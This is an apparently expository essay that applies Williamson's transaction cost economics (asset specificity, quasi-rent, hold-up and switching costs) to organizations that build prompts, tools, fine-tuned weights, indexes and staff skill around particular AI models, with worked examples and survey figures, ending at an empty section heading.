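# The economics of dependence on AI systems: asset specificity, hold-up and switching costs

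## The economics of depending on one supplier

Transaction cost economics studies what it costs people and firms to make deals, enforce them and adjust them when circumstances change. It grew out of the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Oliver Williamson, who won a Nobel prize in 2009 for his work on the question, based much of his answer on how much value equipment and skills lose when a firm changes partners, which can be anywhere from very little to most of it. A firm that has invested heavily in equipment and skills that only one partner can use depends on that partner, even if it chose the partner freely from many. Organizations that build their work around an AI model also make this kind of investment, and the vocabulary economists developed for factories applies to them with some changes.

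### A factory and its supplier

Suppose a washing-machine factory buys its motors from one outside company. The motor has an unusual shape, so the factory has cut its housings to fit, bought an assembly rig that holds only this motor, and trained its fitters on it. The supplier has bought machine tools that make nothing else. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, described a case like this, in which the part needs special equipment, the equipment requires one large outlay, and few other buyers want the part. The supplier is then stuck with the deal because its tools would earn little elsewhere. The buyer is also stuck because a company with ordinary tools could make the motor only at a high cost.

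Asset specificity is the share of value an investment loses if its owner moves it to the next best use or partner. *Asset Specificity* (Snyder, 2024), a teaching note on high-tech industries, gives the example of an iPhone connector that does not fit Android phones. In the factory, specificity is low for the delivery lorries and high for the assembly rig.

This differs from the accountant's distinction between fixed and variable costs. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, pointed out that lorries and aircraft count as fixed costs although their owner can easily use them for other work, while much of what a firm spends on teaching workers its own ways of doing things counts as variable but cannot be recovered. The relevant concept is sunk cost, the part of an outlay that the owner cannot recover by selling the asset or using it elsewhere.

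What the owner stands to lose is the quasi-rent, which is a subtraction:

quasi-rent = value of the asset in its present use − its value in the next best use

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, worked the sum for a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs the owner $1,500 a day, and the purchase price, spread over the life of the press, comes to $4,000 a day, so the owner exactly breaks even. If the owner hauled the press away and put it to work elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is therefore

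$5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day.

The owner makes no profit at all and still has $3,000 a day to lose. (At a break-even rent the quasi-rent is just the sunk part of the purchase price, $4,000 less the recoverable $1,000.)

How much of it the publisher could take depends on who else wants the press. Suppose a second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. The first publisher can then cut the rent to just over $3,500 and gain almost $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, it could take almost all of the $3,000, because the owner would accept any rent above $2,500 rather than move the press. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses the other's sunk, specific investment to extract better terms after the deal is made.

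None of this requires a monopoly in the ordinary sense. Klein and colleagues stressed that any number of press owners may have competed for the publisher's business, and that the dependence appears only once someone has installed a press. Williamson called this change from many competing bidders before a contract to two mutually dependent parties after it the "fundamental transformation".

For the buyer, the same facts amount to a switching cost, which is everything a user must spend or forgo to move from one supplier or system to another. The washing-machine factory would need a new rig, recut housings and retrained fitters, and would lose output during the change. If these come to $400,000 and a rival's motor would save the factory $300,000 over the life of the product, the factory stays with its present supplier. It is in a state of lock-in, where the switching cost exceeds the gain from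 a better alternative. The present supplier could charge up to $100,000 more over the same period before the factory had reason to leave.

### Why a contract does not settle the matter

A careful contract signed before anyone cuts a housing gives only partial protection. Williamson's explanation rests on two assumptions about people.

Williamson took the first, bounded rationality, from Herbert Simon, who described human behaviour as "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". People try to plan ahead, but they cannot foresee every event or work out the right response to each one. For example, the price of copper may double, a regulator may tighten the efficiency standard, or the factory may want a quieter motor in year three. An incomplete contract cannot specify what each party must do in every future circumstance. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson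 argued that all complex contracts are incomplete because of bounded rationality.

Opportunism, the other assumption, is self-interest pursued with guile. It includes lying and stealing, but Williamson mostly had in mind subtler conduct, such as disclosing half the facts or disguising a preference as a necessity. The press owner in the earlier example could demand a higher rent by alleging breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs, which Klein and colleagues note would be hard to disprove in court. Williamson's 1979 argument required only that some people behave this way and that others cannot easily identify them in advance. He softened this further in 2009, writing that most people do what they say most of the time. Opportunism matters in the exceptions, when something unplanned has happened and a lot of money depends on the response.

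Williamson's argument depends on both bounded rationality and opportunism. If people had unlimited foresight, the parties could write a contract that covered every contingency, leaving no room for opportunism. If people had limited foresight but were never devious, they would need only a general clause in which each side promised to disclose what it knew, act for the joint profit and divide the gains by an agreed ratio. Because people have limited foresight and can be opportunistic, contracts have gaps that one side can exploit at the other's expense. When the factory asks for a quieter motor, the supplier has a reason to exaggerate what the change would cost, and the factory has a reason to doubt even an honest figure. The two sides then haggle over changes that would benefit both, or nobody proposes them.

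Williamson himself called this picture of human nature "stark and rather jaundiced". He put obedience at the opposite end of the scale from opportunism. An obedient agent has no interests of its own, and he thought utopian writers assumed far too readily that people were like this. In a passing remark in 1985, he gave the robot as an example of an obedient agent, though only "within a limited range of responsiveness".

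### Kinds of specificity and forms of governance

The 1985 book lists four kinds of asset specificity, and the Nobel lecture adds brand name and timing:

- Site: two plants stand side by side to save on transport and stock, and moving either would cost a great deal.
- Physical: a tool or die has features that suit only one product.
- Human: people have learned skills by doing this particular work, often with these particular partners.
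- Dedicated: a supplier expands its ordinary capacity only because it expects one large customer to buy the output.
- Brand name: money spent on a reputation benefits only the seller who owns the name.
- Temporal: the value depends on the moment, as with a seat on one particular flight.

Human specificity is the hardest kind to see on a balance sheet. In 1979 Williamson illustrated it with a story from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had watched a Hungarian factory import a machine for blowing light bulbs. The factory ran it for a year without producing one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany, because the Hungarians had no way to buy the skill needed to run it.

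Skill of this sort also builds up during a contract, so a deal that looked easy to leave at signing may be hard to leave at renewal. Harada (2026), in *The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies*, criticizes most earlier models for treating specificity as a fixed number. In Harada's model, a firm adds to its stock of relationship-specific capital each period, and part of the stock wears out, much as machinery does.

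The parties can manage their dependence through the way they govern the transaction, meaning their arrangements for handling changes and disputes. Williamson distinguished three broad ways to do this.

In a market, each side protects itself by being able to leave, which works well for standard goods because the buyer can quickly find another seller. A long-term contract keeps the two firms separate but adds safeguards, such as an arbitrator who can fill gaps in the contract, or commitments that would make it costly for either side to leave. If one firm owns both stages of production, a common boss decides what to do when plans change.

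Williamson pointed out that owning a supplier has its own drawbacks. A division that no longer keeps its own profits has weaker incentives than an independent company, and internal politics grows with the firm. An outside supplier can also pool the orders of many buyers and so produce more cheaply. He therefore argued that a firm would never take over a supplier to save on production costs alone. It does so when asset specificity is high and disturbances are frequent enough that bargaining with an outside supplier costs more than the added bureaucracy of owning one.

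Some partial protections cost less than owning the supplier. Williamson observed in the 1985 book that if the specific asset is a set of movable dies, the buyer can own just the dies, then take them back and invite new bids if trouble comes. The buyer can also reduce the specificity itself by redesigning the product around a more standard part, at some sacrifice in performance. This option appears only in a footnote in the Nobel lecture, but it may be the most practical advice in the theory for anyone still designing a system.

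There is extensive evidence for the central prediction that higher specificity goes with more ownership. Williamson cited more than 800 empirical tests by 2006, and the surveys he relied on found them broadly supportive. Some theoretical work, however, departs from the prediction. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* finds that high specificity can favour staying separate when outside options matter and investments have several dimensions. Harada's model also gives a reason to stay separate, which is that firms that merge early to protect an investment may stop short of the stage at which what they have learned becomes useful to other industries. Harada's result is formal and has no data behind it, but the prediction is still better read as a strong tendency than as a rule about what any one firm should do.

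### The layers of an AI system

An organization that adopts AI builds several layers that differ a good deal in specificity. One example is an insurer that uses AI to read claims and draft decisions.

The core of an AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts through training until the model turns an input, such as a claim letter, into a useful output. The developer often keeps these numbers on its own computers and charges for each request. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the numbers and run it, subject to a licence.

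The AI system consists of the model, the harness and the data connections. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The insurer's harness includes written instructions (prompts) on what counts as water damage, a tool that looks up a policy, and a rule that sends every payment above a certain sum to a person. The data connections link the harness to the insurer's records of policies, past claims and correspondence.

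The insurer has shaped its staff and procedures around the AI system. Its claims handlers have learned where the model tends to go wrong. Managers have rewritten the checklist and the chain of approval, and perhaps cut the number of handlers. Economists call spending on such changes complementary investment, meaning that it is worth more when the AI system is in place.

Some of this would keep most of its value after a change of model. A clean database of past claims is useful with any AI system, or without one. But a prompt that an engineer has tuned over months to one model's habits may need rewriting for another, and a handler's feel for one model's mistakes is a form of human specificity, as in the Hungarian light-bulb example.

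In the motor factory example, as in Williamson's standard case, both sides are stuck because the supplier has also bought tools for this one customer. A company that sells the same model to thousands of customers has usually made no investment that depends on the insurer, although it may set aside computing capacity for one very large client. Without such an arrangement, the buyer has made nearly all the specific investment, so the mutual restraint that comes from both sides having something to lose is weaker.

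### Depending on a supplier, on a model, or on AI as such

People who say that an organization is "locked in to AI" may mean that it depends on a supplier (the company that sells it access), on a particular model, whoever sells it, or on AI as such, because it can no longer do the work without some AI system. The quasi-rent measures value against the next best alternative, which differs in each case, so each kind of dependence calls for a different comparison.

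Suppose the insurer gets $100,000 a month in value from its system after running costs. The figures below are invented, and those for the alternatives already account for the cost of switching, spread across the months.

| Dependence on | Next best alternative | Worth a month | Quasi-rent a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| the supplier | the same model from another seller | $96,000 | $4,000 |
| the model | another model | $80,000 | $20,000 |
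| AI as such | human work | $25,000 | $75,000 |

If the supplier raises its charge by $10,000 a month and another company sells the same model, the insurer leaves. If only one company sells the model, the insurer can't change sellers without changing models, and it is better off paying anything up to $20,000. The $75,000 matters only if every suitable model becomes unavailable or unaffordable at once, for example because a regulator forbids automated claims decisions.

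The three kinds of dependence can also occur separately. A supplier may replace an old model with a new one, so the insurer keeps its contract but loses the model its prompts were written for. If the company hosting an open-weight model fails, the insurer loses its supplier but can run the identical model elsewhere the following week. An insurer that can switch suppliers and models freely may still have nobody left who knows how to assess a burst pipe. Reducing one dependence can even deepen another, since a manager with a second model on standby will feel safer about letting the last experienced claims handlers go.

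## What an organization builds around a particular AI model

Many companies send their AI requests through a gateway, software that sits between their own applications and the firms that sell models. An engineer can point the gateway at a different model by changing a single line, but most of the work of switching lies in the parts of the AI system that people have fitted to the old model. Investments in those parts can lose value when the model goes, so the insurer from the previous section cannot switch models as easily as it switches brands of printer paper.

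### How long a change of model takes

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system (one that customers or employees already depend on) in the past twelve months while keeping the surrounding application. Among those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, including 36% that needed more than a month. Only 13% described the change as almost effortless.

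The new model performed at least as well as the old one at 55% of the companies. At the other 45%, either performance fell and engineers had to rework the application, or the company went back to its original model. That is a poor record for a change that companies presumably make to get better answers or a lower price.

These percentages have a fair amount of sampling error. In August, 162 enterprises in the same survey series named their main platform for running AI agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). If the October survey was about that size, the 70% is based on roughly 76 companies, and the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. VentureBeat did not ask which parts the engineers reworked. The answers also exclude companies that considered the work and kept their old model, so the average company would probably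 face more work than these answers suggest.

In a survey of 542 US executives and decision-makers whose organizations pay for AI, 89% thought they could change AI vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day (Flanigan, 2026, *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*). Two thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those, or 38% of the whole sample, said the move failed or took far more effort than they had expected. Since only 11% of the sample doubted that they could switch within four weeks, at least 27% had been through a difficult or failed migration and still expected to manage the next one in that time.

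The survey came from Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications to one another and to AI models, and Flanigan recommends its product as the way to keep switching easy. A migration can also go badly and still finish in three weeks, so the two answers do not strictly contradict each other. But VentureBeat found that 36% of the companies that changed a model needed more than a month. The comparison suggests that executives underestimate the work, though it is loose because Zapier asked about vendors and VentureBeat asked about models.

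Stacklok, another seller, argues in *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026) that companies save money by sending each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough, which only works if switching is cheap. It lists context, tools, policies, memory and tests as the parts most likely to get stuck with one provider. Stacklok promotes an "open agent platform" that would let companies own these parts, so it also gains from worry about being stuck. Its list is still sensible, and engineers with nothing to sell on this point name many of the same items.

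### Why the same interface does not give the same behaviour

An application programming interface (API) is the agreed format in which one program sends a request to another and receives an answer. Several model providers accept requests in the same format, so a developer can send requests to a new model by changing one line of code. The interface specifies where the instructions go, how to attach a tool and how the reply is structured, but not the content of the reply.

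With older kinds of software, the agreement usually goes further. If the insurer moves its records to a new database that accepts the same query language, a request for all burst-pipe claims above $10,000 returns the same claims as before, because the language defines the correct result as well as the form of the question. No such definition exists for a model's output. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), software picks one, and the process repeats. The probabilities depend on numbers set during training, so two models that different companies trained on different data will continue the same text in different ways.

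Even a small difference between models can stop an application. The insurer asks for a verdict of "covered" or "not covered". The old model returns only the verdict, but the new one adds a sentence of explanation, and the insurer's program can't process the reply. That failure is at least visible, whereas Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes a less obvious and worse one in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*. A pricing agent that interprets its instructions differently could cut a price, and the company might sell 10,000 items before anyone noticed. He adds that even two models from the same provider can't be assumed to interpret instructions the same way. Customers also may not always know that a model has changed. iStart's *AI promise meets lock-in reality* quotes a report's warning that models can change behaviour without a formal release.

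Companies that sell automatic switching run into the same limit. Tetrate offers a mode that picks a model for each request, but its technology chief, Varun Talwar, told a VentureBeat event that the product could not yet fully determine which model suits which task. His customers try it on one team and extend it only if the answers stay as good and costs fall. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem as one of transplanting in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. An application built around one model's idiosyncrasies, they write, may be costly to move to another provider's products.

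### Prompts, tools and agent workflows

A prompt starts as a plain description of a task and becomes specific to one model as engineers correct that model's mistakes. For example, an insurer's engineer sees the model mistake condensation for a leak, adds a sentence forbidding this, tests the prompt again and moves on to the next fault. After a few months, part of the prompt describes what the insurer wants, such as its definition of water damage, which any model would need. The rest corrects the old model's faults. A new model may not have those faults, and the corrections can then do harm. A model that follows instructions more literally might reject every claim that mentions condensation, including those with a real leak.

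After a change of model, someone has to work out which sentences in the prompt state the insurer's rules and which correct the old model's faults, often without notes. Flanigan blames part of the trouble with migrations on small adaptations that nobody documented because they were supposed to be temporary. An engineer can cut the prompt back to the insurer's rules, test it on old claims, and add corrections only for the new model's faults. To prevent the problem, Gualtieri recommends keeping prompts simple and precise, and splitting a large agent into several smaller functions if necessary. A precise prompt leaves less for the model to fill in, so different models are more likely to respond to it in the same way.

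A tool definition is a short text that gives the model a tool's name, purpose and inputs. The code behind the tool, which fetches a policy from the insurer's records, works with any model. The definition's format also transfers fairly well between models, partly because many companies use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data. The software-security company Snyk examined 3,044 enterprise environments and found agents, MCP servers or both at 46.9% of the organizations using AI, according to Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026).

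The way a model uses the tool is less likely to carry over to a new model. For example, the old model may always have looked up a policy by its number, while the new one, given the same definition, sometimes enters the customer's surname, gets four records back and uses the first. The request is validly formatted, so no error message appears. The engineer can reword the definition for the new model or change the tool so that it accepts only a policy number. Changing the tool is the better investment because it also works for every later model.

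Agent workflows add these differences together. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and chooses the next step itself. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps, an error at any step spoils the claim, and the old model gets each step right 99% of the time. It handles

0.99^20 ≈ 82%

of claims without an error. If the new model manages 97% per step with the old prompts and tools, the share drops to

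0.97^20 ≈ 54%.

A tester who looks at single steps could easily miss a two-point difference, but its effect compounds across the steps, and a third of the claims that used to go through now fail. Improvements at each step compound just as much, which is one reason companies keep trying new models.

Ben Kus, the technology chief of the document-management company Box, expects the harness to cause the largest differences in results, larger than those from the choice among today's leading models. Box therefore tests harnesses and models in combination. If his view holds elsewhere, a company that changes only the model has tested it with just one of many possible harnesses, and possibly a bad match.

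Workflows can also tie a company to its supplier. VentureBeat's *Claude's next enterprise battle is not models* argues that a model is easier to swap than an agent runtime, the software that runs an agent and keeps track of its progress. In Marshall's August figures, 53 of 162 enterprises named OpenAI's platform as their main one, 39 named Google's and 18 named Anthropic's, so about two thirds had built mainly on software from a company that also makes models. Even if such a platform can call a rival's model, leaving the supplier means rebuilding the workflow elsewhere.

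### Fine-tuned weights and search indexes

Fine-tuning means training a model further on an organization's own examples, which changes some of its weights, the numbers that training sets. These changes are useless in another model. Engineers often store them as a small file of corrections to particular weights, and in another model those corrections would apply to weights with different functions, if they fit at all. An organization that switches models therefore has to pay to repeat the training and check the result.

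PayPal learned this while building a shopping agent. Its engineers moved to a smaller, faster model, and fine-tuning it improved accuracy, but not enough. The company later decided to do less fine-tuning, in effect taking the advice in Williamson's footnote to choose a more standard part. Ren Zhang, who runs AI products there, told VentureBeat that fine-tuning takes a specialist team and has to be redone for each new model.

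A company that changes models can reuse its training examples if it still has them. For about half of the organizations using AI models, Snyk could not link the models to the data that trained or fine-tuned them. Much of that data belongs to the model makers, but a company that loses track of its own examples loses the only part of its fine-tuning that it could reuse.

Search indexes are more complicated because they depend on a separate model. To find relevant passages in a million old claims, the insurer runs each passage through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search index stores these lists. When a handler asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a list, and the index returns the passages whose lists are most similar.

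Two embedding models turn the same passage into unrelated lists of numbers, often of different lengths, so the insurer can't compare a question embedded by one with an index built by the other. To change embedding models, it must process every passage again and reset the threshold at which a passage counts as close enough. The computing may cost very little. Processing five million passages of 300 tokens each costs $150 at $0.10 per million tokens. Checking that the new index still finds the right claims takes much longer than the processing.

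All of this applies only if the embedding model changes. The insurer can replace the model that writes its decisions and keep the index, because that model receives the passages as ordinary text. Snyk found that organizations commonly use open-source models for embeddings and retrieval. A company that runs its own copy of such a model can keep it indefinitely, so no supplier can force it to rebuild the index.

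### Stored memory and cached context

Some AI systems save facts from one session for use in later ones, such as a customer's preferred way of hearing about a claim. If the insurer keeps these facts as text in its own database, any model can read them. But *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes memory that the provider keeps behind its API, where developers can't easily search it, correct it or export particular facts. Another company's model can't access it either. Memory kept this way is an investment specific to the supplier, and the insurer could lose it even if it found the identical model elsewhere.

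Cached context is also specific to one model. A model keeps nothing between requests, so an application resends the whole history of a conversation each time. Processing that history takes a lot of computation, so providers cache the intermediate results and charge much less for the repeated part. The history is "warm" while the provider still holds these results and "cold" when it must recompute them. Another model can't use the results because they depend on the original model's weights.

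Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured how much more a user is charged after leaving a provider that has their history cached. They sent the same history to an old provider that had it cached and a new provider that did not, twenty times at each of three lengths. In each round, they put a different marker in every sentence so that no leftover cache could lower the new provider's price. The new provider charged 1,225% more than the old one at 10,000 tokens and 2,529% more at 200,000.

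Those percentages compare the new provider's charge for a first, or cold, reading with the old provider's charge for a repeat, or warm, one, which makes leaving look very expensive. When Lu and colleagues compared the two providers' cold charges, the new provider was 44 to 47% cheaper. In the table, the old provider's warm charge is 1 at each length, and the other charges are derived from Lu and colleagues' percentages.

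| Length of history | Old provider, warm | New provider, cold | Old provider, cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1 | 25 | 45 |
| 200,000 tokens | 1 | 26 | 47 |

The premium is therefore the value of the old provider's cache, and it disappears whenever the old provider clears that cache to make room. A user who switches pays the premium once for each history, after which the new provider has its own cache. In the terms of the previous section, this is temporal specificity, since a user who waits until the old provider has cleared a conversation from its cache can switch without paying the premium.

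Reading in the 100,000-token history also costs little, about 1.5 US cents at the new provider's list price. An insurer with 10,000 open claims of that length would pay around $155. With an expensive model such as Claude Fable 5.2, at the $8 per million input tokens that Marshall reports, it would pay about $8,000, which is still modest compared with several weeks of engineers' pay.

The experiment covered only two providers, DeepSeek and Qwen, so the exact ratios will not hold everywhere. But a lower price per token can be misleading with other providers too, because models divide text into tokens differently. In the experiment, the same history came to 1.34 to 1.40 times as many tokens at the new provider. At that ratio, a rival that charges 20% less per token would cost more than the old provider.

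Lu and colleagues also tested whether users could save money by moving a shortened history, and the answer depended on the task. Compressing the irrelevant passages in legal contracts left the quality of answers almost unchanged, but deleting any one of the early observations from their 100 artificial agent transcripts cut the success rate from 100% to 1% or less. An agent in the middle of a job needs its whole history, so it is simplest to let the old model finish the job and give the new model only fresh ones.

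### Tests, certification and staff skill

A test suite is a set of inputs with a way to judge the outputs, for example 2,000 old claims with the decisions that experienced handlers reached. Because it describes what the insurer wants from any model, most of it can be reused when the insurer changes models. The suite is most useful in the week of the change. Kimberly Bloomston, the technology chief of the software company 6sense, told IT Brew that her company's bank of tests turns a model swap from a leap of faith into a regression test, the routine check that new software still does what the old version did.

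Tests that require the old model's exact wording need revising, because they will fail good answers that are worded differently. Engineers also tend to write tests for faults they have seen, so the tests cover the old model's weaknesses thoroughly but may miss the new model's entirely. Bloomston includes evaluation history among the hardest things to move. The insurer can learn little about a new model from the old system's monthly scores, although the test cases remain useful.

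Companies seem to be growing more careful about relying on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents in VentureBeat's August survey let certain changes go live on test results without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The 19-point drop in one month may partly reflect who answered. If the caution is real, every change of model takes more of people's time.

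A safety certification loses more when the model changes, because it records that an authority has checked a particular system for a particular use. When engineers change a few lines of ordinary software, they can often show that the rest works as before and limit the new check to those lines. A new model may change any output, so the old evidence no longer supports the approval. The insurer can reuse its list of hazards, its pass marks and its procedure, but it has to run the tests and obtain the approval again, as armed forces do when they recertify a system after changing its model.

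Staff skill with one model carries over only partly to another. A claims handler who has read a thousand of the old model's drafts knows that it misses second leaks and overestimates the cost of carpets. With a new model, she keeps checking the carpet costs and misses errors elsewhere. She still has the habit of checking, but she has to relearn where to look. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares software developers' experience to using a kitchen knife whose shape, weight and edge keep changing.

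### What carries over to the next model

To estimate how specific its assets are to one AI model, a company first needs a list of what it has built, which is hard to compile. When Snyk counted the tools, indexes and other software around AI models, the average organization's AI footprint was about three times as large as its list of models suggested. Nearly half of the companies declared no model in their code and used AI through other firms' products. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that companies often aren't sure what they need to migrate.

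Suppose the insurer has made such a list and recorded what each asset cost to build (the figures are invented for this example). The insurer plans to replace the model that drafts decisions and keep its embedding model.

| Asset | Cost to build | Cost to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, labelled claims data | $170,000 | $0 |
| Search index | $20,000 | $0 |
| Test suite | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent workflow and tools | $120,000 | $40,000 |
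| Fine-tuned weights and their examples | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Prompts | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Staff skill | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Certification | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $155,000 |

About 26% of the insurer's investment is specific to this model, because it would have to spend $155,000 of the $600,000 again if it switched. Clean data and tests make up over 40% of the original spending but only 6% of the repeat spending.

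Data and tests lower specificity in different ways, though. If the insurer spent another $100,000 on cleaning its data, the share would fall to 22%, but the next change of model would still cost $155,000. Tests reduce the cost of the change because engineers can use them to find quickly what has broken. Suppose everything else would cost twice as much to redo without the test suite, since the insurer would learn of many faults only from its customers' complaints. The change would then cost $290,000. The tests cost $80,000 to build and save $135,000 the first time the insurer changes its model.

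Marshall notes that a new best model arrives every few months, and a company that wants to keep up faces weeks of rework each time. Capital in Harada's model wears out gradually, but much of what a company puts into prompts and fine-tuned weights lasts only until it next changes AI models. Bloomston's company keeps such assets to a minimum. It gives up some of the performance that comes from fitting a system closely to its model, and a company that expects to keep a model for several years may reasonably choose the closer fit.

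## How a competitive purchase becomes a hold-up problem

A company buying its first AI system can usually choose among several suppliers. Two years later it may have only one it can afford to use, even though the others still want its business. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation." It matters most at renewal, when the price is open to negotiation again and the company has already fitted its work to one model.

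### From open bidding to renewal

Suppose a bank wants an AI system to answer its customers' questions. Two suppliers offer equally good models for $2 million a year, and the bank signs a one-year contract with one of them. The table lists what each side would lose by walking away at each stage. (All the figures for the bank are invented.)

| Stage | The bank would lose | The supplier would lose |
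|---|---|---|
| Open bidding | almost nothing | the cost of preparing a bid |
| Contract signed | the payments it has promised | one customer, plus damages for breach |
| Adaptation, after six months | $1.5 million in rework, plus those payments | one customer, plus damages for breach |
| Renewal | $3 million in rework | one customer |

The bank's costs build up during adaptation. Engineers correct the prompts, call-centre staff learn which answers to check, and the compliance department approves the system. Each step is small and sensible, so the bank becomes dependent without anyone deciding that it should.

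At renewal the losing bidder still offers its model for $2 million a year, but the bank would have to spend another $3 million to use it. A new tender therefore does not put the bidders back on equal terms. Williamson made this point in his Nobel lecture, saying that the large group of bidders shrinks both during the contract and at renewal.

Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) gives the example of a private company that runs an African water system on a 30-year contract. If the company doubts that the government will renew, it has a reason to stop maintaining the pipes as the contract nears its end. If the government signals that it will renew, the company has a reason to let the service get worse. An AI supplier could have similar reasons to neglect a customer it expects to lose, or one it knows can't leave.

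### What the supplier can charge

The bank now needs three more years of service. Moving to the rival would cost

3 × $2 million + $3 million = $9 million.

The present supplier can therefore charge up to $9 million, 50% more than the $6 million price when two firms were bidding, and the bank would be no worse off accepting than refusing. Bargaining determines how much of the extra $3 million the supplier gets. If the two sides split it equally, the bank pays $7.5 million, or $2.5 million a year.

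The $9 million ceiling assumes that AI is worth at least that much to the bank. If the bank could go back to a staffed call centre for the equivalent of $8 million, the ceiling would be $8 million. The $9 million figure also assumes that the rival will commit to its price for three years. Otherwise, the bank might pay to switch and then face another hold-up from the rival.

The switching cost also limits how much a supplier can overcharge. The insurer in the previous section could change models for $155,000, so its supplier could extract roughly that much at most. A supplier that expects to overcharge later may offer a low introductory price to win the first contract, which compensates the customer in advance for part of the overcharge.

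### Why the buyer invests too little

An overcharge only transfers money from the bank to the supplier. The waste occurs earlier, when a bank that expects the overcharge decides not to tailor its work closely to the model.

Suppose an investment of x million dollars in prompts, training and new procedures yields 4√x million dollars, all of which is lost if the bank leaves its supplier. The net gain to the bank and supplier together is 4√x − x million dollars. Investing more increases this gain until x = 4, because up to that point each extra dollar adds more than a dollar to the yield. At x = 4, the yield is $8 million and the net gain is $4 million.

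Once the bank has spent the money, however, the supplier can threaten to withdraw, which would make the bank's investment worthless. If the two sides agree to split the yield equally, the bank keeps 2√x but has paid all of x. Its own gain, 2√x − x, is largest at x = 1, where the yield is only 4 and the joint net gain falls to 3. If the bank invested the full 4, the yield would be 8, and the bank's half would only cover its investment.

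| Share of the yield the bank keeps | The bank invests | Yield | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 2.25 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Half | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 2 | 1.75 |

The supplier loses from this too. Under the equal split, it gets 2 and the bank gets 1. If the supplier could commit to a fixed payment of 2.5 whatever the yield, the bank would invest 4 and keep 8 − 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so both would be better off. The commitment has to be binding because, once the bank has invested, the supplier could get 4 by renegotiating.

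Similarly, in Harada's model, a firm builds up less relationship-specific capital if it keeps a smaller share of the returns. Klein and colleagues added that firms worried about hold-up spend money on protection, such as larger inventories and standby facilities that they would not otherwise want. An AI buyer does the same when it pays for a second supplier purely to strengthen its bargaining position. 6sense's policy of minimizing model-specific assets could also be a response to this risk, although frequent model changes would justify much of it even if every supplier were honest.

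### What an AI contract leaves open

The obvious protection is a contract that fixes the terms before the bank invests. Williamson noted that contracts have more serious gaps when they run longer and when more features of the deal may need adjusting. AI supply has many such features, and several can change within a year.

According to TechTarget's *7 best practices to avoid AI vendor lock-in*, AI contracts often include multiyear commitments, stepped prices and renewal terms that make leaving expensive. A provider may also change or withdraw a service that its customer's system depends on. A multiyear commitment can therefore bind the buyer to pay without giving it the protection it needs against changes to the service.

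Even if the contract fixes the price per token, the bank's bill can rise. If a new version of the model writes answers that are a third longer, the bank pays a third more for output. Usage limits can have a similar effect. If the supplier caps the number of requests per minute and the bank needs twice that number on Monday mornings, the supplier can charge a premium for the extra capacity while still honouring the agreed price per token.

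The supplier may also change the model's behaviour or narrow the permitted uses. iStart warns that models can change without a formal release, and a customer that can't show when a model changed will struggle to prove a breach. A change in permitted uses is easier to see, but the customer can still lose by it. If the supplier bars its model from discussing debt repayment, a bank that built a debt advice service on it loses what it invested in that service.

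Retiring a model can weaken the supplier's position. Suppose the supplier withdraws the bank's model, and fitting the system to its successor would cost $2 million. The rival's model would still cost $3 million to adopt. Because the bank must now rework its system either way, moving to the rival costs only $1 million more than staying, so the supplier can overcharge by at most $1 million instead of $3 million. The retirement is expensive for the bank, but it is also the best time to invite new bids.

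If the contract does not cover one of these points, the supplier normally decides, because it owns the model and runs it on its own computers. The economists Grossman and Hart define ownership as the purchase of these residual rights.

Even a clear contract may not help a customer that can't wait for a court to enforce it. Klein and colleagues observed that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't. A newspaper that misses a day loses that day's sales, so a press owner could threaten to stop printing even if doing so were illegal. A book publisher can delay a book while it finds another printer. By the same logic, the bank's live customer service is more exposed than a project to summarize old files, even if both run on the same model under the same contract.

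TechTarget recommends exit clauses that guarantee data portability. These are worth having, but clean data was among the cheapest assets on the insurer's list to reuse. The bank would gain more from a renewal price set by formula, a promise to keep a named version available, and long notice before that version is retired, because these terms cover the assets that lose the most value in a move.

A price increase alone doesn't prove hold-up, because the supplier's costs may have risen. A better test is to compare what the supplier charges existing customers with what it offers new ones for the same service. If existing customers pay more, the difference probably reflects their cost of leaving.

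### Weaker recourse against poor quality

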